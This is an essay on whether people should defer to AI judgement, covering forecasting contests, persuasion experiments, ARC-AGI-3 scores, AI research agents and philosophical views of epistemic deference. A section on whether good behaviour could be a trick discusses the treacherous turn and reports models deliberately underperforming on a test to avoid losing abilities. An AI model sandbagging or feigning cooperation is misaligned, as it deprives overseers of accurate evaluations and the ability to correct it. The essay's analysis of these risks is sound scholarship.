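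More computing power doesn't by itself give a mind information that its data lack. Suppose a planner wants to predict which bakeries will close next year. The records of 100 bakers are identical, but 70 of the bakers intend to stay open and 30 intend to retire. If they all stick to their plans, even a computer a million times as fast can do no better from these records than predict that all 100 will stay open, which is right for 70 of them.

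Asking the bakers would give the right answer every time if they were all honest, and 90 times in 100 if one in ten of each group lied. But if banks refused loans to anyone who admitted planning to retire, every baker might claim to be staying, and the planner would again be right only 70 times. So the planner needs a way to ask people, and they need a reason to tell the truth.

People have argued for decades about whether computers could solve Hayek's problem. In 1967 the socialist economist Oskar Lange wrote that a computer could solve an economy's equations in less than a second. Hayek's argument, however, was mostly about where the numbers in those equations would come from.

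Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI weakens this obstacle because it can turn much local and tacit knowledge into data and process far more data in one place. They expect this to favour more centralised decisions. Hayek's shipper is a good example. Large ships now broadcast their positions and usually how deep they sit in the water, which helps analysts estimate how full they are.

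Machines can also learn some skills that people can't explain. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support workers, some of whom received suggestions from an AI system that had learned from past conversations, including those of the best workers. With its help, workers resolved 14 per cent more problems an hour on average, and new and less skilled workers resolved 34 per cent more. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues think the system passed on habits that the best workers had never written down. It could do this because the company had a record of every conversation, whereas a hospital has no such record of how an experienced nurse can tell that a patient is getting worse.

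Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela reply in *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023) that much economic knowledge doesn't exist until people buy, sell and compete. A baker may not know what she would do if flour doubled in price, so nobody could collect that answer from her in advance. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde has stressed that people also have reasons to hide what they know from a planner.

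These are good objections to the idea that a planner could simply copy all the knowledge held by people in an economy, but they are weaker support for the claim that people on the spot will always judge better. If the baker doesn't know what she would do, a system that had observed how thousands of other bakers coped with rising prices might guess better than she could.

### Asking people and simulating them

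A superintelligence could fill many of these gaps by asking questions, and people may sometimes be more open with a machine. In a 2014 experiment, Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk to a character on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid to reveal things about themselves than those who believed a person did.

People can also be wrong about themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* gives the example of Kate, whose therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother. She believes him, although she actually trusts her mother, so she would give a sincere but false answer if asked. An observer who saw how often she turned to her mother for help might judge her trust more accurately than she does.

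Another possibility is to simulate people. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model use the transcripts to answer survey questions as each person would. The simulations matched people's answers about 69 per cent of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only about 81 per cent of the time. The interviews captured a lot about how people would answer, but the researchers could build the simulations only because people had agreed to talk.

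A better simulation might predict whether the patient would accept a drug that could cause a bleed. A perfect prediction would be as accurate as her own knowledge of her decision, and might be available before she knew it herself. But Zagzebski points out that a copy of a choice is not a choice. Even if the doctor knew that the patient would refuse the drug, she would still have to ask, because the patient would not yet have refused it.

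## What have comparisons of human and machine judgement found?

Psychologists were comparing human judgement with simple formulas in the first half of the twentieth century. Researchers now also compare people with AI systems in diagnosis, forecasting, persuasion, games and scientific research. None of these systems is superintelligent, so people who beat them might still lose to a more powerful system. But where people already lose to today's AI, or even to a formula, their cognitive limits are a disadvantage.

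### Experts and formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about people. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts and forms an opinion, while in the statistical method, a formula combines the facts the same way every time. A parole board, for example, could discuss each prisoner or add up points for age, offence and earlier convictions. Meehl found up to 20 studies that compared the two methods, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

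In 2000 William Grove and four colleagues combined the results of 136 studies that compared experts' judgements about health and behaviour with predictions from formulas. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They did clearly better than the experts in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and clearly worse in 8. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from an interview with the person.

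Formulas of this kind have no understanding, and many use only a handful of facts, but one of their advantages is consistency. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he worked out a formula that imitated how that person weighed the test scores. In most cases the formula was more accurate than the clinician, because it applied the clinician's own weights the same way to every patient.

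Meehl also described a case in which people should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula correctly gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema on any given Friday. Someone who hears that he broke his leg this morning should predict that he will stay at home. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to appear in its data. The doctor who sees her patient wince has the same kind of advantage over a system that works only from the record.

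People see too many exceptions to a formula. Suppose a formula for a yes-or-no diagnosis is right in 80 cases out of 100. A doctor who overrules it in 5 cases, and is right in 4 of them, raises the total to 83. A doctor who overrules it in 20 cases, and is right in 8 of them, lowers the total to 76, even though she catches twice as many of its mistakes. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reported in 1989 that clinicians who could overrule a formula tended to be like the second doctor. They thought clinicians who overruled it less often might gain an advantage, but nobody had tested this properly.

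### Do people and AI judge better together?

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average result for the combination would beat only about 41 per cent of the better partner's results.

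Results varied widely around the average, depending on the task. According to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), combinations of people and AI often did worse than the better partner alone at making decisions, but showed promise at creative work. Results also depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. In one experiment, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. In another, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, whereas people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for overruling it.

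Those experiments all came out before the middle of 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors a set of difficult written cases and let half of the doctors use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did only slightly better, with a median score of 76 per cent compared with 74 for those without it. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had written, scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

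Written cases suit a machine, however, because somebody has already examined the patient and decided what to write down. A doctor working only from the record can't notice anything that was left out of it.

In a Swedish breast cancer screening trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29 per cent more cancers than radiologists who worked without it, and had 44 per cent fewer scans to read, according to results published in 2025. This is good evidence that AI can help radiologists, but it doesn't show that radiologists improve on the AI, because no group in the trial relied on the AI alone. Many other trials also lack an AI-only group, so they can't show whether the human still adds accuracy.

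### Forecasting world events

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that both tasks leave little room to improve on human performance. In forecasting, much of the error may be unavoidable.

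Forecasting is a fairly good test of judgement because nobody can look up the answer in advance. The strongest human competitors are superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in past tournaments. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Most people could therefore have been much more accurate, even if superforecasters were already close to the limit.

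ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions ask about regular series of figures, such as share prices. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events, so they call for more judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, says that AI matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI had done before. The system's overall accuracy was too close to theirs to say which was better.

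The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024 and never answered the questions given to the 2026 systems. The institute therefore estimated how they would have done, and it acknowledges that such estimates become less reliable over time. The strongest objections have come from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the result. The company argues in *Not So Fast* that superforecasters resist overreacting to the news, whereas an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves. It also says that no language model has equalled its superforecasters in work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small.

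The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old predictions by giving professional forecasters and AI bots the same questions at the same time. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team and those of the ten best bots into another. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals won. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far:

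| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is so small that chance alone would produce one at least as large about 94 per cent of the time if the teams were equally good. The professionals did better as individuals, taking the top four places and six of the top ten on a leaderboard that ranked every person and bot separately. In the spring they had taken nine of the top ten. There were only ten professionals and 274 bots, so a bot would almost certainly have come first if luck had decided the order.

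Bots have had more success in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, bots came first, second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants in the summer of 2026. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Mantic's bot came second, ahead of every human. Mantic's chief executive, Toby Shevlane, says in CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) that the bot did well partly by not following the crowd. It gave the eventual winner of Colombia's presidential election a 40 per cent chance early on, when other forecasters gave him about 30. This one case proves little, since both forecasts put his chance of winning below half.

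The cup is a weaker test than the contest with the professionals because its entrants are not necessarily the best in the world. Its questions also look ahead four months at most. A forecaster at Mantic thinks people still have an edge over periods of years, but capable bots haven't existed for long enough to check. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thought they had come close, though by then he worked with a company that makes one.

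On this evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has not failed. The best bots have roughly caught up with the best people, but nobody has shown that they are meaningfully better. The tie could mean that both sides are near the limit of what anyone can predict, in which case the bots should level off. It could also mean that the bots are improving steadily and have only just reached the professionals' level, in which case they should soon pull ahead. The bot team rose from −20 to almost zero in about a year, and one or two close results are too few to tell whether it has stopped improving.

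Even if accuracy levels off, people will be at a disadvantage because their forecasts take longer and cost more. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, whereas one from the company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. Someone with fifty decisions to make this month could get machine forecasts for all of them, but human forecasts for perhaps one or two.

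### Changing people's minds

AI has a much clearer lead at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about British policy, had a text conversation with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

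The human persuaders included the best of 1,154 entrants in a separate persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers who typically had about 10,000 conversations behind them, and 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, and the researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations.

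| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points |
| Best entrants in the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 points |

No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average. The AI's lead came mostly from its speed. It wrote about 294 words per message in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It then made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37, and persuaders who made more claims generally changed people's minds more.

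In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. On average, people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years.

Most of these effects didn't last. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

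The results are evidence against the idea that skilled people are already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be, at least in short text conversations between strangers. They don't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who were writing about persuading people to act against their own interests. People usually lose nothing by changing their opinion about a policy, and many are glad to give 20 pence to a children's charity. Trying to talk people into handing over their savings would be a closer test, but researchers couldn't run it ethically.

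Persuasiveness is also a poor measure of judgement. In these experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was wrong. If a machine wins an argument with a doctor by producing reasons faster than she can, she may still be right about the patient.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

Griffiths's comparison of children with language models suggests that people need far less experience than machines do. ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games released in March 2026, tests one version of this claim. Nobody tells players the rules or the goal, so they have to work them out by trying things. People who had never seen the games solved all 135, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, though not every person necessarily solved every game.

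The score depends on how many actions the AI takes to finish each level. The standard of comparison is the second-best of ten people who played the game for the first time:

score for a level = (person's actions ÷ AI's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the AI would score 25 per cent. An AI that took about 26 per cent more actions than the person on every level would score about 63 per cent overall.

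At first the machines did terribly. The best score in March was 0.37 per cent, which ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, later revised to about 0.5 per cent for a different model. Six months later the best score in the standard setup was 62.7 per cent. Some models did far better when they could keep more of their earlier reasoning:

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps more of the model's reasoning |
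|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI measured the 38.3 per cent itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the model lost its reasoning after each action in the standard setup and had to start again. A person who forgot their thoughts after every move would also struggle. Part of the model's apparent lack of intelligence was therefore a lack of memory, which engineers could fix by changing two settings. In late October, an EconoTimes report on Astra's two scores (2026) still gave the September results.

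ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of game levels. Astra turned each game into a set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track what was happening. So people no longer have the advantage of needing less trial and error than the best machine, at least in these games.

The score counts actions, though, and leaves out how much the machine thinks between them. Running Astra through the test in the standard setup cost about $26,000. The score also leaves out what the machine learned beforehand. Astra's designers could have prepared it for this sort of puzzle, because the format had been public for months. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes some evidence that preparation mattered for Opus 5. On a private set of similar puzzles, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor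 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor on one game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

That evidence comes from a single set of puzzles and concerns a different model from Astra. Even if Astra can learn any new game in fewer moves than a person, it started with vastly more training than a person gets in a lifetime. Griffiths's point about the total amount of experience therefore still holds, but it isn't a reason to expect people to outperform machines when both face something new.

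### Research without an answer key

Most of these comparisons use questions whose answers someone can eventually check, such as whether a patient has cancer or whether a candidate wins an election. The machine-written proofs of late 2026 are similar, since a computer can check each step. These tests provide little evidence of how well a person or machine chooses a question, decides that an approach has failed, or weighs a patient's risk of bleeding against the risk of a clot.

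Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied a task with no answer key. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an AI agent, a program that can plan and carry out a long task by itself. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model learned from. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credits for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

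The agents did all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault they met. Nine of the eleven experts surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with ideas much like those of the human researchers. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave them up when the first results were poor. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after 5. The other tried a few ways of using signals inside the model, found none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

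The agents had already received similar criticism. Kirgis and colleagues had let them send drafts to AI reviewers, one of which pointed out that the failure of six hand-picked measures didn't show that every measure would fail. But the AI reviewers also listed many minor faults, and the agents gave the serious ones no special attention. They added caveats to their conclusions and kept the same design. So the human reviewers found few faults that the AI reviewers had missed, but were better at recognising which ones were fatal.

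The study was very small, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers. They had also spent months on the same questions, which gave them expertise but may have made them prefer their own methods. Kapoor and Narayanan, who had predicted that AI would have little advantage in some areas, were on the team. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in much the same ways. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models, which may do better.

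A shortage of resources doesn't explain these failures. Each agent had more than half of its $3,000 left at the end, even though the researchers had encouraged it to spend the rest. The argument that a larger mind will always do at least as well as a smaller one assumes that it can tell when to try something else. These agents had enough money to start again with better data, and their reviews gave them good reasons to, but they didn't.

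## If a system judges better than people do, should people defer to it?

A doctor who accepts that a system is better than she is at diagnosing clots still has to decide what to believe when it disagrees with her. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed his principle of epistemic deference for a far more powerful mind. To defer in this sense is to take another's judgement as a guide to what to believe, in place of or alongside one's own. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

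1. On most topics, a superintelligence's beliefs would probably be more likely than ours to be true.
2. If another mind's beliefs about a topic are more likely than ours to be true, we should defer to it on that topic whenever feasible.
3. So on most topics we should probably defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible.

Bostrom's words "probably, on most topics" allow for subjects on which people know better, perhaps because they have local knowledge that nobody has written down. With "whenever feasible", he also exempts people who can't get the superintelligence's opinion in time. EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* keeps the second qualifier but drops the first, so it sounds as if it covers every topic. But the entry calls the principle a heuristic, and heuristics can have exceptions.

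The principle concerns what a superintelligence believes, but people would learn only what it told them. It would therefore have to be honest as well as accurate, and people would need some way to know this. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) uses a definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger that includes such conditions. Under this definition, an epistemic authority for someone is much better placed than they are to answer questions in some area, and is able and prepared to help them. The person must also correctly believe that it can and will help.

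### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority's decision should replace the reasons it rests on. Suppose two neighbours take a dispute about a fence to an arbitrator. If they then weighed her decision against the arguments she had already heard, there would have been little point in going to her. Linda Zagzebski applied this idea, called preemption, to belief. In her view, an authority's belief replaces a person's own reasons for and against it, rather than being added to them.

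The main argument for preemption is that someone who always follows a better judge will be right as often as the judge is, while someone who sometimes prefers her own opinion will usually be right less often.

Lange discusses three standard objections to preemption and thinks AI makes each of them worse:

- An authority may not have considered everything that a non-expert knows. People who are used to a very accurate system may wrongly assume that it has.
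- A member of a cult may take its leader for an authority and stop weighing her doubts. An AI system might also control much of what its users read, and it doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt in ways that would warn them.
- A doctor who gives up her own reasons for a diagnosis, and gets none in return, has an answer that she doesn't understand.

The cult example is a problem for any kind of deference, since someone who has heard only the leader's side will find that all her evidence supports him. Losing understanding is a real drawback, but a doctor can remember her reasons and look for better ones without counting them against a more accurate verdict. The objection about missing evidence is stronger, because a system that never had the doctor's evidence isn't like the arbitrator, who had heard everything.

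Lange's alternative is a total-evidence view, on which the system's answer is a strong reason to weigh together with one's own. In practice, people would defer to a recognised authority unless one of four conditions held:

| Reason to withhold or reconsider deference | Example |
|---|---|
| The question is outside the area in which the system has proved reliable | Researchers tested it on adults, and the patient is a child |
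| The system seems to be biased or to repeat its errors | It relies on an oximeter that reads too high for Black patients |
| A comparably reliable person or system disagrees | A second system with an equally good record finds no clot |
| The user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider | The doctor saw the patient wince |

Lange thinks few current systems are reliable and open enough to count as authorities. Some narrow systems for reading medical images come close, if they have passed rigorous clinical tests and doctors can question odd results.

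### When the doctor and the system disagree

Suppose a system is right 95 per cent of the time about whether a patient has a clot, and a doctor is right 70 per cent of the time. Half the patients have a clot, both judges are equally accurate for patients with and without one, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases we would expect:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 665 | 285 |
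| System wrong | 35 | 15 |

The doctor and the system disagree in 320 cases, and the system is right in 285 of them, or about 89 per cent. So on the total-evidence view, the doctor should be about 89 per cent confident in the system's answer when they disagree and about 98 per cent confident when they agree. If she follows preemption and adopts the system's usual accuracy as her own confidence, she will be 95 per cent confident in both cases.

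The difference in confidence seldom changes what she should do, because both views favour the system's answer. It could matter if she were considering a dangerous operation worth the risk only if the chance of a clot was above 92 per cent. If the system found a clot and she didn't, she would operate under preemption but not under the total-evidence view.

The system is right 95 times for every 5 times it is wrong, so the doctor needs evidence stronger than 19 to 1 to reverse its verdict. Her ordinary judgement is right only 70 times for every 30 times it is wrong, or about 2.3 to 1. If she also sees the patient wince, and wincing is three times as likely in patients with a clot as in patients without one, her evidence rises to 7 to 1, which still isn't enough. But if a colleague at another hospital phones to say she scanned the patient this morning and saw a clot, the doctor should believe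 her colleague. When there is time, the doctor can also tell the system what she has learned and ask again, as Lange suggests.

The doctor's and the system's errors may not be independent, since a strange case can mislead both. If the doctor is wrong in every case that the system gets wrong, the system is right whenever they disagree. If the doctor is right in all 50 of those cases, the system is right in 300 of their 350 disagreements, or about 86 per cent. So at these levels of accuracy, the system is more likely to be right when they disagree, however much their errors overlap, unless the doctor knows something special about the case.

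Preemption may still be the better policy for people who overestimate their own evidence. Clinicians who could overrule a formula tended to do this. If the doctor followed her own judgment in a random quarter of the disagreements, her accuracy would fall from 95 per cent to just under 89.

The strength of evidence needed to overrule the system rises quickly with its accuracy. If the system is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the doctor would need evidence favouring her own judgement by more than 999 to 1. If the system were also epistemically efficient, meaning that she couldn't predict its errors from the evidence they shared, she could justify overruling it only if she had evidence the system didn't have.

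### Recognising a better judge

People can recognise a better judge without being able to judge as well themselves. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can see that a program keeps beating grandmasters, even without understanding its moves.

A fairly short track record can be enough to tell a more reliable system from a less reliable one. On 20 yes-or-no questions, a system that is right 95 per cent of the time has about a 74 per cent chance of getting at least 19 right, while one that is right 70 per cent of the time has less than a 1 per cent chance.

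But a system can earn a track record only on questions whose answers people eventually learn, and people may want its advice on other questions too. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) warns against inferring broad competence from success at a narrow task. For example, a model that is good at finding pneumonia on chest scans may miss rarer diseases. A superintelligence's record on diagnoses would likewise be weak evidence of how good its advice is on running a country for the next century.

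Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone told that they are 83 and 97 can confirm it in a minute. Computer-checked proofs are similar. The doctor can order a scan to check the system's claim that a patient has a clot, but she can't easily check a claim that one treatment will be better for the patient in 20 years. A dishonest adviser could tell the truth about everything people can check and lie about the rest.

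A second system can help. If two systems are each right 95 per cent of the time and make independent errors, they will be right 99.7 per cent of the time when they agree. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the doctor's own judgement, which is right 70 per cent of the time, should decide. Even a much weaker judge can therefore be useful when better ones disagree. But if both systems learned from the same records, they may make the same mistakes, and their agreement is then much weaker evidence.

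In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so the judge could recognise a flaw she would never have found alone. However, in the persuasion experiments described earlier, inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Those conversations had no opponent to point out the errors, so the results leave open whether debate would work, though they show that it would depend heavily on the opponent.

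### Could good behaviour be a trick?

Honesty is harder to establish than accuracy, because a dishonest system that knew people were testing it would have a reason to behave well. An AI whose goals conflict with ours might cooperate while people could still stop it and turn against them once they couldn't, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. It might also deliberately fail difficult tests to seem less capable.

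The philosopher and legal scholar John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares this argument with a debate about God. Some atheists point to suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as a deer dying unseen in a forest fire. They argue that a good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering, so God probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists reply that people understand too little about good and evil to conclude that suffering is pointless just because it seems so. Bostrom similarly argues that people can't conclude that a superintelligence is benevolent just because it seems so.

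Critics say that sceptical theism can undermine moral decisions. Suppose a sceptical theist finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding. If she can't tell whether the child's suffering is necessary for some greater good, she can't know whether to help. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn may raise a similar problem. If an AI could hide its abilities perfectly, no one could rule out that an existing AI is already doing so.

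Danaher considers two opposite conclusions. One is that this result is absurd, so people should go back to trusting careful tests. On this view, doubting a machine because it might behave differently tomorrow is like doubting that the sun will rise. The other is that the danger is real and even worse than Bostrom thinks, so people should stop AI research altogether. Danaher sees one reason to be more suspicious of an AI than of God. If God made everything, everything people see is some evidence of God's intentions, whereas they might know an AI only from artificial tests.

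A swindler who repays several small loans to get a large one is a better comparison than the sun, because the sun doesn't know that anyone is watching. The possibility looks less absurd than it did when Danaher wrote in 2015. In 2024 Apollo Research reported that some language models deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead to some of their abilities being removed.

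A test of a system's honesty can be informative if a dishonest system would often fail it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is dishonest, and an honest system always passes. If a dishonest system would pass nine times in ten, a pass lowers the chance of dishonesty only to about 9 per cent. If a dishonest system would pass only two times in ten, a pass lowers the chance to about 2 per cent. A superintelligence might be very good at recognising tests, so the intelligence that makes its beliefs worth having could also make its honesty harder to confirm.

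### Reasons on display

Many AI systems now show users a series of reasoning steps, often in a shortened form. Lack and colleagues think these steps can mislead people who use them to decide whether to trust the answer. The steps may not match the process that produced the answer, and they can make a system look like a careful thinker.

Lack and colleagues argue that people defer to a system when it seems to think and they also believe it is more expert or accurate than they are. Seeming to think isn't enough by itself, since nobody doubts that other people can think, but we wouldn't ask just anyone to calculate a dose of medicine. Their conceptual paper draws on studies of how people respond to explanations but doesn't test this account with an experiment.

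In one of those studies, an AI's explanation conflicted with known medical facts, and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Another found that explanations made people more likely to follow wrong advice. But the effect depends on the reader's expertise. In a study of skin diagnoses, explanations made lay people more likely to go along with the AI, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its mistakes.

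Lack and colleagues conclude that designers should discourage asking models to give users reasons for their answers. They prefer to rely on evidence about results, as doctors do when they prescribe a drug that works in trials even though nobody fully understands how. This is good advice when users can't check the reasons. But a doctor who wants to know whether the system considered her patient's wince has to find out what information it used. A list of the findings the system received would help her, and would be easier to check than a fluent story about how it reached its answer.

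### Losing the habit of judging

Even an accurate and honest system might harm the people who rely on it. The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman base a version of this worry on Aristotle's account of practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, the ability to weigh the details of a situation and decide well. Someone asked by phone to donate to police officers' orphans, for example, has to consider whether the caller is honest, what she can afford and which other causes need help. Aristotle thought that people become generous by making many such decisions well.

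Eisikovits and Feldman argue that AI is taking over the everyday decisions through which people develop this ability, such as whom to hire and whom to give a loan. They compare this with the case of Lois Forer, an American judge. A man who had lost his job panicked about feeding his family and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. Forer gave him less than the minimum sentence and let him go out to work during the day. After a higher court insisted on the minimum, she imposed it and resigned.

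They argue that people would lose something by deferring to AI even if it became fairer than we are, because many of us value both the results and our own ability to judge. They also worry that people who stop practising judgement in some areas may become worse at it in all of them.

Whether practical wisdom declines in this way is partly a question for psychologists. Pilots keep up rarely used skills in simulators, and people who no longer decide on loans would still use their judgement to bring up children and settle quarrels with friends. A more serious difficulty is that the mistakes people make while practising often harm others. If a loan officer judges 70 per cent of applicants correctly and a system judges 95 per cent correctly, letting the officer decide so that she can exercise her judgement means that 25 more applicants in every 100 get the wrong decision.

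Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku try to keep the benefits of both judging for oneself and deferring. Under their principle of epistemic heed, people should use their own reason as much as possible and pay attention to a superintelligence's opinion whenever they can. A person would first reach her own conclusion, then look at the superintelligence's answer and reasons. If the answers differed, she would treat this as a sign that she might have made a mistake. When the superintelligence was clearly in a better position to judge, she would tend to accept its advice.

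One objection is that working out one's own answer is a waste of effort if the superintelligence is right anyway. Tsai and Ku compare this effort to walking somewhere when a car would be faster. People who walk for their health know that driving is faster, but they have another reason to walk.

This is a sensible way to learn, like attempting a problem before looking up the answer. Yang, in *Against Moral Deference*, also thinks that disagreements with a machine could help people develop practical wisdom. But the method may take too long in an emergency, and it teaches people much less if they can't follow the superintelligence's reasons. It also leaves open how often a person should keep her own answer after a disagreement. If she often does, she gives up much of the superintelligence's accuracy, but if she almost never does, she ends up with nearly the same answers as someone who defers.

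### Taking moral advice

Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, suggests that a superintelligence might be better than we are at ethics, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. People often make moral mistakes because they get the facts wrong, contradict themselves or fail to imagine how others feel, and a powerful mind might avoid these mistakes. If moral questions have no true answers, a superintelligence couldn't know the answers better than we do, but it might still show us what our own values imply. Bostrom also holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, in which case excellent moral thinking wouldn't guarantee good behaviour.

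Many philosophers find something odd about deferring on moral questions, even to a reliable judge. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, gives the example of someone who wonders whether it is wrong to eat meat. Nobody minds if she takes a friend's word that animals can suffer, but it seems stranger if she takes the friend's word that eating them is wrong, without asking why.

Hills explains the oddity by distinguishing moral knowledge from moral understanding. Suppose a nurse hears from a superintelligence that it would be wrong to hide a diagnosis from a patient, because the patient needs it to make her own decisions. On Hills's account, a nurse who understands this has six abilities. She can:

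- follow someone else's explanation of why it would be wrong
- explain why in her own words
- conclude that hiding the diagnosis is wrong once she knows that the patient needs it
- reach the right conclusion in a similar case, such as hiding the risks of an operation
- give the correct reason when told only that hiding the diagnosis is wrong
- give the correct reason when told only that the similar action is wrong

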